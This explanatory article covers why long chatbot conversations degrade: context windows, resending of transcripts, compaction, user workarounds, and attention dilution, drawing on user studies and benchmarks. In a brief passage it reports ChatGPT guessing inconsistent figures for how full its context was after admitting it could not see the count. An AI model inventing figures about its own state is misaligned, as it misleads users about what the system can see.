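# Long conversations with AI chatbots: why they degrade and how users manage the context

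## What a chatbot reads each time you send a message

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is an application built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. When people use a chatbot for work that runs over dozens or hundreds of messages, such as drafting a thesis chapter or debugging a program, the answers often get worse. The chatbot misses something the user told it earlier, returns to an idea the user has dropped, or drifts off the subject. To see why, it helps to know what the model receives. Each time the user sends a message, the application gives the model the text of the conversation again from the start, or as much of it as the application's designers have chosen to include.

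### Tokens and context

Models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A short word like "cat" can be one token, while a long word splits into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. Images and audio also use tokens. A small image counts as 258 tokens and each second of audio as 32, so an hour of recorded speech comes to about 115,000.

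The context is all the text the model works from when it writes a reply. It normally opens with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the chatbot's maker on how the model should behave and format its answers. Users rarely see this text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session in the company's coding tool Claude Code, allots 4,200 tokens to the system prompt. The user's messages and the chatbot's replies follow in order, along with any files, search results and descriptions of the tools the model can use. The newest message comes last.

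The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its reply. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which takes up space in the window. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models keep the reasoning from earlier replies in the context by default, while the service removes it for most older models.

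### The model keeps nothing between turns

A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot. The model retains nothing of the conversation between turns. In its guide for developers, OpenAI describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". In one of the guide's examples, the first request is for a joke and the second is for an explanation of why it is funny. The model can answer the second request only if that request also includes the joke.

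Chat applications store a transcript of each conversation, which lists the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. In the background, they send this transcript back to the model with each new message. In the simplest design, the transcript is a linear history, a single sequence that grows only at the end.

Some services store the transcript for the developer. OpenAI's service can store a conversation under an identifier or let each request point to the previous response, so the developer sends only the new message. The model appears to remember the conversation because the service puts the earlier text back into the input. When each request points to the previous response, OpenAI bills for all of that text. Features that carry facts from one chat into another also work by adding text. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists "memories" among the things that take up space in ChatGPT's window.

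The amount of rereading adds up quickly. Suppose each exchange adds 500 tokens, 100 from the user (some 70 words) and 400 in reply. With the first message the model gets 100 tokens. With the second it gets 600, because the whole first exchange comes along, and with the third 1,100. By the 40th message the input is 19,600 tokens, and once the reply is in, the transcript holds 20,000. The inputs for all 40 messages sum to:

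100 + 600 + 1,100 + … + 19,600 = 394,000 tokens

The user typed 4,000 of those tokens. The total input for *n* exchanges is 250*n*² − 150*n* tokens, so it grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. At 80 exchanges, the transcript has doubled to 40,000 tokens and the total input has quadrupled to about 1.6 million. System instructions add to this total because they are also sent with every request. But the context window limits each request separately. This conversation would fit easily into a 200,000-token window because no single request comes near that size.

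### What caching saves

To avoid processing the same opening text 40 times, providers cache it. They store the results of the computation on the beginning of the input and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for ordinary input to GPT-6 Astra, $1 for cached input and $12.50 for text cached for the first time. In the example, 374,400 of the 394,000 input tokens are repeats. If all of them came from the cache, the input would cost about 62 cents instead of $3.94.

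Caching also saves time, because a model has to process its entire input before it can write the first word of a reply. Epoch AI, a research group, measured this delay for several models with almost none of the text cached. Its fitted estimates for GPT-6 Sol were 1.3 seconds at about 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds at about 850,000.

Cached text still occupies the context window, as Anthropic tells developers, and the model still uses it to write each reply. A wrong figure in the fifth message therefore affects the 40th reply as much as it would without caching.

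This kind of cache helps only up to the first point where the new input differs from the old. Epoch AI deliberately prevented caching by putting a new 16-digit number near the start of each request, so that the service could reuse nothing after it. An application that edits or removes an early message unintentionally has the same effect, and has to pay for processing everything that follows. It is therefore cheaper for chat products to add new messages at the end and leave earlier ones unchanged.

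### The model's window and the product's window

The newest models from the three largest makers can take in about a million tokens, or roughly 600,000 to 800,000 English words. Anthropic lists 1 million for its current models and 200,000 for older ones. OpenAI's *Compare models* showed 1,050,000 for its two latest models on December 4, 2026. Google lists an input limit of 1,048,576 for its Gemini 3 text models. AI Toolbox (2026), a site with guides to AI products, reports the same limit for Gemini 4.

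Those are the windows developers get when they send text to a model directly, through an API. Someone using the chat product may get far less. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a window of 500,000 tokens in chat, half its window through the API. For ChatGPT, the fullest recent list is in AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), which took its figures from OpenAI's plan table in September. Google publishes its own figures for the Gemini app.

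| Chat product | Window, in tokens | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, fast "Instant" models | 27,000 on Free; 54,000 on Go, Plus and Business; 128,000 on Pro and Enterprise | AI Toolbox, September 2026 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning models | 256,000 on Go, Plus, Business and Enterprise; 400,000 on Pro | AI Toolbox, September 2026 |
| Claude, paid plans | 1 million for the newest models; 500,000 or 200,000 for others | Anthropic, November 2026 |
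| Gemini app | 32,000 without a plan; 128,000 on Plus; 1 million on Pro and Ultra | Google, May 2026 |

The ChatGPT rows may already be out of date. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI listed windows of 16,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Instant on the free plan and 32,000 on Plus, but its current help article, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, gives no window sizes. The article says the free plan uses GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model. If the September figure still holds, a free user gets less than 3% of that window.

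The user's own input gets only part of that small window. System instructions, memories, reasoning and the reply share the rest. In June 2026, when the window for free users was 27,000 tokens, OpenAI said they had room for about 12 pages of their own input. That is roughly 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, based on Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens equal about 500 pages and Google's estimate that a million equal 1,500.

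### What an application can do near the limit

A conversation that keeps growing will eventually exceed any context window, and the model can't handle this by itself. If a developer sends Anthropic's API more text than the window holds, the API returns a prompt-too-long error. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what their application will do, and products handle it differently.

The crudest method is to drop the oldest messages. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces, including its own, can run on a "first in, first out" basis. With a window of 27,000 tokens and system instructions of 4,000, the example conversation has room for 46 exchanges. When the 47th begins, the interface drops the first, which is often the one in which the user explained the purpose of the conversation. The model no longer receives that exchange, even though the user can still scroll up and read it.

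An application can instead replace earlier messages with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Claude does this on paid plans when the user has code execution switched on, and shows a notice that it is "organizing its thoughts". Details left out of the summary are no longer in the context, but Anthropic keeps the full chat history so that Claude can refer back to it. Compaction can happen well before the window is full. Epoch AI reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, compacts by default before the context reaches 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the GPT-5.6 models can hold. OpenAI charges developers double for input above that threshold, so cost may be one reason, although OpenAI has also said that avoiding bloated contexts is a design goal.

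With retrieval, the application instead stores the material outside the context and brings in only the parts that seem relevant to the latest message. Claude's "projects", which group files and instructions for one body of work, do this with their contents. The store can be much larger than the window, but the quality of the reply depends on whether the search finds the right passages.

The application can also end the chat. Digital Today, citing a 2026 report by the technology site TechRadar, describes a ChatGPT notice that reads "This conversation has reached the maximum length" and sends the user to a new chat. Early messages may have stopped affecting the replies well before the notice appears, and users have no gauge to warn them. When one user asked ChatGPT how full the conversation was, it said it could not see the count, then guessed 60 to 80 percent of a comfortable length, and in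 another reply about 70 percent. Some models do get a running count of the tokens they have left, but among Anthropic's models, only two older ones do, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose someone planning a trip tells a chatbot early on that their budget is 900 euros, and sixty messages later it recommends a hotel that would use up that budget in two nights. Several different things could have gone wrong, though the user will say the chatbot forgot.

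The budget may no longer be in the context, because the application dropped the message or a summary omitted the figure. If so, even a more capable model could not have used the figure, and the user has to supply it again.

The budget may instead have been in the context all along, but the model failed to use it. Models tend to become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when all of it fits in the window, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot. Context forgetting is a broader term for any failure to use something said earlier in a reply, whether or not the text was still in the context.

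In other cases, the context may contain both the budget and material that conflicts with it. Suppose the user gave a budget of 1,500 euros, the chatbot planned an itinerary to match, and the user then cut the budget to 900. The old figure and itinerary are still in the transcript, which the model receives again with every message. Outdated or mistaken material that keeps affecting later replies is called context pollution. Repeating the correct figure adds another line to the transcript but doesn't remove the misleading ones.

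It can be very hard for users to tell which of these has happened. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* collected complaints in 2026 from people who expected the advertised million tokens. One wrote that Gemini lost track of instructions and code within the same chat after 25 to 30 messages on average, and put the working limit at roughly 16,000 tokens. An application that sends the model only the latest part of the conversation would produce that pattern, and a model that receives the whole conversation but overlooks much of it might too. Some users said they got the full window in AI Studio, another Google platform, which suggests that the application is at fault and not the model. But the complaints are unconfirmed, and Google had not replied to Android Authority's questions when the article appeared.

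## What users run into and how they cope

Most conversations with chatbots are too short for these problems to appear. One of the main public records is WildChat, about a million conversations from a free website whose visitors used OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their transcripts. The average WildChat conversation has 2.54 exchanges, each consisting of a user message and its reply (Jin, Xu and colleagues, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025), and nearly 60% have fewer than 1,000 tokens (*ThoughtTrace*, 2026). Commercial logs look similar. Users of one customer-service chatbot sent a median of three messages per chat, and in about a quarter of chats the customer wrote only once (*Screen Before You Serve*, 2026).

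A small share of conversations runs much longer than the rest. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted the chatbot replies that users followed with another message, which excludes one-question chats. The median was 3 per conversation and the mean 11.2 for publicly shared Gemini conversations, compared with 3 and 7.5 for shared ChatGPT conversations and 2 and 3.3 for WildChat. A few very long chats raise the means, though people may also be more inclined to share long conversations than short ones.

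Conversation length depends a good deal on the task. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that people talk for longer when they are learning, seeking advice, reflecting or brainstorming than when they request a single piece of output. In extreme cases, some people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months, over hundreds of conversations.

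All of these counts depend on where one conversation stops and the next begins. If someone leaves a long chat and continues in a new one, the logs show two shorter conversations. A single transcript may also hold several unrelated conversations. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 US volunteers, with more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. They split long sessions wherever the topic seemed to change, which produced some 395,000 conversations of about three prompts each. A long session can therefore be a series of short conversations on different subjects, and the model still receives text from the earlier ones.

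### Repeating, correcting and giving up

Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify user messages in WildChat conversations longer than one exchange. About 27% refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, and another 5% repeated a request without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth exchange, refinements and feedback made up 83% of what users wrote. Some of this is ordinary work, since the category includes requests for more detail, but people who stay in a chat that long seem to be mostly trying to get the same answer right. The chatbots dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need less correcting.

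A user who disputes one reply is more likely to dispute the next. In Biswas and Lin's data, users challenged the next reply 35% of the time after a challenge, but only 10% of the time after accepting an answer. About three-quarters of that gap remained when the researchers shuffled the turns within each conversation, so most of it exists because some conversations are contentious throughout. The rest could reflect corrections that didn't work, although it's impossible to tell from the logs whether the user or the chatbot was right.

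How much users struggle also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues looked at conversations about money and health, and treated repeated prompts and requests for clarification as signs of struggle. Both were more common when people were comparing options, doing research or learning something unfamiliar than when they were looking up a fact. Learning also tends to produce long chats, so the users who struggle most may often have the longest ones.

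Nobody can read abandonment directly from a log. A chat ends in the same way whether the user got what they needed or gave up. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, instead asked 17 people, 15 of them technology professionals, what they do when they want to change something they told a chatbot earlier. Participants could choose several answers:

- 16 send a follow-up message with the correction.
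- 12 copy the earlier prompt, change it and send it again.
- 6 edit the earlier message where the product allows it.
- 4 start a new chat.
- 1 usually doesn't correct anything.

Editing may be unpopular partly because of the products these people use. Sixteen of the 17 named Gemini among the chatbots they knew best or used most, and Gemini lets users edit only their latest message, according to Barry and Hines.

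A few users have tried to erase the conversation by typing a command such as "clear". O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python programming and found five examples. The website had no such command, so it sent the word to the model as another message, along with the whole conversation.

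### What heavy users complain about

Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of daily habits in *Conversations in Space*. Before designing their own chat interface, they studied eight professionals who had used chatbots in at least ten sessions a week for six months or more. Five were software developers and three were researchers working on user interfaces.

Their first complaint was that earlier material was hard to find. One participant spent so long scrolling back to an uploaded file that they lost their train of thought. Another couldn't find a "perfect function" from about 20 messages earlier and sometimes had the chatbot write it again. Someone who closed the tab and came back an hour later had to reread the whole conversation.

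Small changes were also hard to get. Six of the eight disliked having to choose between accepting an answer as it was and having the chatbot redo all of it. When one asked for a fix to the third paragraph of an essay, the chatbot changed the whole essay. Another said that when an answer was 90% right, they were "scared to ask for changes because it might ruin what is already working".

Seven of the eight participants had trouble trying out an alternative. If they did it in the same chat, the discarded attempts stayed there. One participant called the result "a graveyard of half-finished ideas" and could no longer tell which approach was current. If they opened a new chat, they had to move the background over by hand. One participant kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open, one for each line of thought. Another typed "BRANCH:" into the chat to mark where a new direction began.

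Amin and colleagues also surveyed 24 other people, aged 21 to 54, before showing them the new interface. They were students, researchers, software engineers and other professionals, and most used chatbots often. Some kept everything in one long thread. One of them said they would fill the chat with unnecessary detours and eventually have to restart it. Others divided the work, for instance by getting a plan from one chat and opening a new chat for each step. One did both, splitting a topic only if it had natural divisions. The published results include individual quotes but no totals, so they don't establish how common each habit is.

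Barry and Hines point out that ChatGPT and Claude create a branch when a user edits an earlier message. The feature is easy to miss because it is behind an edit button. One respondent complained that chatbots have no real undo or branching, so "you're often forced to start over". This person either used a different product or had never come across the feature.

These studies cover small groups of experienced users, mostly in technical jobs or at universities, who have had time to notice what goes wrong and invent ways around it. The studies would miss a beginner who stays in one chat for months and puts up with worse answers, and such beginners may far outnumber the people with 20 tabs open.

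### What each workaround does to the context

Some workarounds add text to the conversation, others replace it with a smaller context, and some change only what the user sees on screen, not what the model receives.

| Workaround | Effect on the context | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restating a goal or correction | Adds a message; everything earlier stays | Typing it again; a longer transcript |
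| Pasting a summary into a new chat | Puts the summary in place of the transcript | Checking the summary; losing what it omits |
| Starting again from nothing | Removes the transcript | Explaining everything again |
| Splitting a task across chats | Gives each part its own smaller context | Repeating the background; comparing by hand |
| Keeping notes outside the chat | None, until the user pastes them in | Copying and upkeep |
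| Editing the output by hand | None; the chatbot's version stays | The user's own labour; two diverging versions |

Restating is usually the quickest option. Jin and colleagues report that in WildChat, follow-ups that refined a request or gave feedback averaged 272 characters, against 725 for an opening request. But restating can get laborious. One of the eight heavy users wrote what they called "enormous prompts" that listed the paragraphs the chatbot must leave alone before naming the one it should rewrite. Because the old text stays in the conversation, restating works better for reminding the chatbot of something it overlooked than for correcting something that misled it. The "BRANCH:" labels have the same limitation, though they may help the user, and perhaps the model, see where a new attempt begins.

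Users carry a summary into a new chat to keep the useful part of the old one and leave the rest behind. Programmers were doing this before the problem had its current name. On June 18, Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog a comment from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The commenter, Workaccount2, complained that models "poison their own context" and suggested calling this context rot. They said output got worse as the context grew, especially if it was full of distractions and dead ends. With Gemini 2.5, they noticed this at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. They coped by regularly summarizing the conversation and pasting the summary into a new chat. They also wanted the user or the model to be able to delete the harmful parts without leaving the conversation.

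The term spread quickly. In July 2025 the database company Chroma published *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a technical report on how models perform as their input gets longer. By September, *P6* (Hamel, 2025) was crediting Kelly Hong with coining the phrase, but the forum comment came first. The meaning also shifted a little, because Workaccount2 was describing both the length of the context and the junk in it, while Chroma's report is about length. This difference matters when writing a summary. Any summary that shortens the text helps with length, but it only gets rid of a mistaken idea if it leaves that idea out, and a chatbot asked to summarise a conversation may well include it.

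Starting again from nothing avoids that risk but loses the most context. The user has to retype or copy whatever still matters, and will probably forget some of it. One heavy user in the study by Amin and colleagues estimated that moving to a new chat took about five minutes, and they did this every time they wanted to try another approach. That estimate covers only the copying, not any time spent later discovering what they had forgotten to copy.

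Splitting a task across several chats makes each one shorter and easier to follow, and one questionnaire respondent did it to get a better overview of the whole job. However, information from one chat isn't available in another unless the product has a memory feature that connects them. If a user plans a trip's budget and itinerary in separate chats and then changes the budget in one, the other still uses the old amount. Users also have to compare results by hand, as one heavy user did with two browser tabs side by side. Another copied individual paragraphs into new chats, improved them there, and put the text back together.

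Six of the eight heavy users kept important output in a separate document, in programs such as Notion, Word or Google Docs. This keeps the text from getting lost in a long chat and preserves it if the chat ends. But the chatbot can't see the document, so a decision recorded only there has no effect on the next reply. One questionnaire respondent took advantage of this by writing side thoughts in outside notes to keep "unnecessary context" out of the chat.

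Seven of the eight edited the chatbot's output themselves instead of asking for another revision. For a small change this is often faster, and it leaves the other paragraphs unchanged. But the edits don't appear in the chat transcript. If someone cuts two sections from a draft in their word processor and then asks the chatbot for a conclusion, the conclusion may well discuss the missing sections, because the transcript contains only the uncut draft. To prevent this, the user has to paste the edited draft back in, and the transcript then contains both versions.

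Neither the interviews nor the questionnaires measured whether any of these habits improved the chatbot's answers. They do show that people are willing to put effort into these habits, which suggests that the problem is a nuisance.

### What people think the chatbot remembers

To choose the right workaround, users need to know what information is in the model's context, and many don't. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. Participants were aged 19 to 27 and mostly current or former university students. The researchers found four views of how chatbot memory works but don't say how many people held each.

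Some participants thought that memory lasts only as long as a single chat, so when the chatbot got stuck on a flawed instruction, they started a new chat to reset it. Zhang and colleagues class this belief as a misconception, which is a bit harsh, since it is true of the transcript and was true of whole products before they had memory features. The belief is wrong when the memory feature has stored the flawed instruction, because the application can then insert it into the new chat. A user who believes that every new chat is blank would have no reason to look for it there.

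Other participants believed the chatbot remembers by training on their conversations. One imagined the company relabelling old chats and feeding them back into the model. These participants tended to worry more about privacy, because they pictured their words becoming a permanent part of a model that strangers also use. Companies may use chats to train later models, but what someone said ten minutes ago reaches the model because the application resends it.

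A third group of participants, often people with some technical experience, thought that the system processes the conversation in some way. One said it adds the dialogue to the original question each time, calling this "the stacking of text content", which is close to how a linear history works. Another thought the memory was the model's own summary of the input, which is roughly how compaction works. Another imagined the system picking out important points and storing them separately, much as memory features do. Each participant described one mechanism, but current products use several at once.

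The remaining participants said they didn't know. Even an AI researcher, who had never used the memory function, lacked a clear picture.

Users' mistakes about what a chatbot remembers rarely appear in logs. O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 programming conversations and found only eight containing a request that relied on an earlier session. One user asked to be reminded of an instruction they had given before, although the website kept nothing between sessions. The true number is probably higher, because the language models the researchers used to pick out candidates could have missed cases, and users who assume the chatbot remembers but don't say so leave no evidence in the logs.

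People also disagree about how much a chatbot should remember. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up chatbots to talk to about their feelings, noticed that ChatGPT didn't consistently remember all their conversations. Six wanted it to keep a comprehensive record so that later conversations could go deeper. Several others wanted to remove conversations. One suggested being able to block certain memories for a while and bring them back later, reasoning that people change. Starting a new chat gives users little of that control, because it drops the entire transcript and may leave the stored memories in place.

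### Losing track of one's own conversation

Users as well as chatbots can lose track of a long conversation. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2023) distinguished the two problems early on, in *C5*, after interviewing five students who used ChatGPT for two to five hours a day. The students sometimes forgot what they had discussed earlier, and ChatGPT sometimes lost the context. Each problem can make the other worse. A user who breaks a goal into smaller questions may follow one of them for a while, then return to the main subject and no longer remember where it stood. It is then hard for them to notice that the chatbot has lost track too.

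In *I Need to Find That One Chart*, Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026) tested this with ten people at a data analytics company who averaged 11 years' experience in data analysis. Each used ChatGPT to analyse a survey of coffee drinkers, as if planning to open a coffee shop. On average, the sessions lasted 69 minutes and had 29.5 exchanges, more than ten times the WildChat average. More than a week later, the participants returned to their conversations to write summaries for an investor and for a business partner. They used SyncSense, an experimental tool that shows an outline and a list of charts and findings beside the transcript.

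All ten participants first had to work out again what the conversation contained and how it was organised. Seven scrolled through the raw transcript at some point, even though the outline was available. One read all of it because they remembered neither their questions nor the results. Four looked for something specific, including the participant whose search for a chart of coffee spending gave the paper its title. An average session had produced 16 different charts, mixed in with long passages of text, so remembering that a chart existed did not help much in finding it.

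In these conversations, the average user message was about 24 tokens and the average reply about 320, so a typical session came to roughly 10,000 tokens of text, not counting code, tables and charts. Most chat products have context windows several times that size. A person can lose track of a conversation even when all of it still fits in the window. The week's delay made this more likely, and the task required people to go back when they might not otherwise have bothered, but returning to old work is a normal part of an analyst's job.

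Most participants added information to their summaries that they couldn't simply take from the chat. Seven supplied background or described steps in the analysis, such as how they had dealt with missing data. One wanted to begin with colleagues' questions and the reason for doing the work, and thought a person would have to supply this. Anyone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long conversation before moving to a new one faces the same problem. If the user never typed the purpose of the work, the chatbot can only guess at it, and the user may be the only one who can add it.

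## Why a model misses things that are still in the conversation

A chatbot can recommend a hotel the traveller can't afford even when the 900-euro budget is still in its context. Much of the explanation is attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier text when it writes the next token.

### How attention works

A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that its layers update in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful at this point in the text, the key represents the kind of information a token can supply, and the value is the content the head passes on.

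Suppose the model is about to name a hotel. Each head then does the following:

1. It compares the query of the latest token with the key of every token in the context so far, which gives each token a score. A better match gets a higher score.
2. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This step, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
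3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

If a head gives "900" a weight close to 1, its output is almost entirely about the budget, but if the weight is 0.01, nearly all of the output comes from other tokens. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the latest token's vector, and the next layer repeats the process. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

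### A calculation for one head

The weights add up to 1 however long the conversation gets, so more tokens have to share the same total. To see how much this matters, take a single head and a context of *n* tokens. One token is relevant, and its score is 8 points higher than the scores of the other *n* − 1, which are all equal. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the others can be set to 0, and e⁰ is 1. The relevant token's weight is:

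e⁸ / (e⁸ + *n* − 1)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the relevant token's weight is 2,981/3,980, or about 0.75, when *n* is 1,000. At 100,000 tokens, it is about 0.03. The token matches the query as well as before, but the total weight is divided among a hundred times as many tokens.

The weight stays at a given level *w* only if the score advantage equals ln(*n* − 1) + ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is constant, so the advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the context's length.

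| Tokens in the context | Weight with an advantage of 8 | Advantage needed for a weight of 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

To keep the same share of the model's attention, a relevant token's score must exceed the scores of irrelevant tokens by another 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for irrelevant tokens whose scores vary at random. Researchers call the loss of attention share as length grows attention dilution.

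### What happens in real models

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a small model. They filled its context with 500 to 10,000 short documents and had it name the one that answered a query. At the layer where the model picks its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000 (about a million tokens). The total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong documents had largely replaced material from the right one. The model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

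With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in that layer scored the right document highest for 33% of the queries, but the model named it for only 18.8%. The 33% figure is a lenient measure, because a match by any one of the heads counts. Still, the gap suggests that the model sometimes located the document and then failed to use it.

Larger models won't necessarily follow the toy model's curve. The toy model trained on only 256 documents at a time, and a model that trains on long texts can learn to give relevant tokens a bigger score advantage. Designers can also multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. When Gollapudi and colleagues did this, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses another option, replacing softmax with a function that can give low-scoring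 tokens a weight of exactly zero. Adding more of those tokens then doesn't reduce the relevant token's weight.

A large model also has many attention heads across many layers. If one head gives the budget a high weight, later layers can use its output. According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), heads differ in how much their scores need scaling as the context grows, so no single curve describes them all. The budget may also take up several tokens or appear in several messages.

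The competing tokens also don't all score the same. Most of a long conversation has nothing to do with the budget and may score far below the current figure, which makes the problem easier than in the toy calculation. But an old budget of 1,500 euros might score as high as the current one. The current figure's weight would then stay below one half, however long the conversation is and however far both figures outscore the rest of the text.

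*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, without logarithmic scaling, a model with ordinary attention couldn't find the one item planted in 128,000 tokens. With scaling, it succeeded 98% of the time. When it had to pick out the right item among several, scaling raised its accuracy from 0 to only 48%.

### Beginning, middle and end

A model can also miss information because of its position in the conversation. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which found that models used information less reliably when it was near the middle of the input than when it was at either end. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a matching bias in attention, with tokens at the beginning and end getting more weight whether or not they are relevant.

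Part of the weight at the beginning goes to what researchers call an attention sink. An attention head's weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is useful to it, so models tend to put the excess on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. In one 4,096-token sample from a conversation with an AI agent, a model with standard training gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context. The training method in *FocuSFT* raised this to 41.4%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink that takes half the weight does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because far more tokens share the other half.

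In a long chat, most of what the user and chatbot have agreed on ends up in the middle, but that doesn't explain every lapse. How much position matters depends on the model and the task, and the largest test of this in 2025 found hardly any effect.

### Chroma's experiments

That test was part of Chroma's report *Context Rot*. Longer inputs often come with harder questions, so a lower score on a long input may not be due to length. Hong and colleagues therefore kept the task the same and varied only the amount of text around it. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

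In most of their experiments, the researchers hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack", and asked a question that only the needle answered. The haystacks were either research papers or essays by the investor Paul Graham. For each combination of needle and haystack, the researchers tested eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Performance fell as the input grew, but the needle's position made no notable difference.

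The wording of the question did matter. For each subject, the researchers wrote eight needles, some close in meaning to the question and others only loosely related. The better models could answer with either kind when the input was short, but as it grew, accuracy fell faster for the loosely related needles. A traveller who wrote "I can't go above 900 euros" and later asks for "somewhere nice near the harbour" is relying on a loose match. Asking for a hotel within the budget would match the earlier message more closely.

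The researchers then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. One distractor gave a professor's advice, another the classmate's worst advice, and another advice the author no longer agreed with. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

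The distractor experiment is probably the most relevant of these to chatbots. A long conversation about one project is full of near-matches, such as earlier drafts, rejected options and figures the user has since changed. In most benchmarks, the haystack is unrelated to the needle, which makes the needle easier to find.

When Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the haystack so that it no longer made sense, all 18 models did better on average than with the original text. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a needle would presumably stand out more when it interrupts the flow of a coherent text. It may instead stand out less, but they offer no firm explanation.

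They also tested the models on chat histories, using 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that developers also use for memory systems. Each question came with either a full history, averaging 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did markedly better with the short version. Letting them reason before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

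The gap in this test measures more than forgetting, because in the short version someone has already found the relevant passages, and the full histories sometimes include distractors as well. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer. That is still a failure for the user, but it is easier to notice than a wrong number of days.

In the last experiment, models only had to copy out a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words, which required no searching or reasoning. The sequence repeated one word except for a single odd one, such as "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". Every model became less accurate as the sequence got longer. Models were more likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Some kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit, and others produced words that weren't in the input. At around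 5,000 words, for example, Qwen3-8B, a small model, began writing about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

The copy has to be as long as the original, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a long input from that of a long output. The task is also unlike most of what people ask chatbots to do. But the experiment does show that errors can increase with length even when the instruction is too simple to misunderstand.

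Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits commercially from evidence that models handle long inputs badly. It published its code, which lets others check the results.

### When the model has found the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a model can answer worse from a long input than from a short one, even when it can find the right passage. They split short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge into the evidence and the question, and put filler text between the two. In a separate check, they had the model recite the evidence and the question word for word.

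Researchers added filler to 1,000 multiple-choice problems, bringing the input to about 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, still recited 970 of the problems perfectly, as many as when they were short, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the filler with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model.

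Two further experiments help narrow down the cause. In one, the researchers put the spaces first and the evidence directly before the question, so the distance between the two stayed the same at every length. Scores still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, another small model. In the other, they kept the distance between evidence and question but masked the filler so that it got no attention. Llama's score for adding up three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens.

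Diluted attention can't explain the masking result, because the masked tokens received no attention. Du and colleagues point to training, which covers some positions in a text more than others, and conclude that length alone harms performance. However, the spaces in the first experiment could still draw attention, and the evidence in the second was still far from the question. The apparent effect of length alone may therefore be two effects, one from diluted attention and one from distance.

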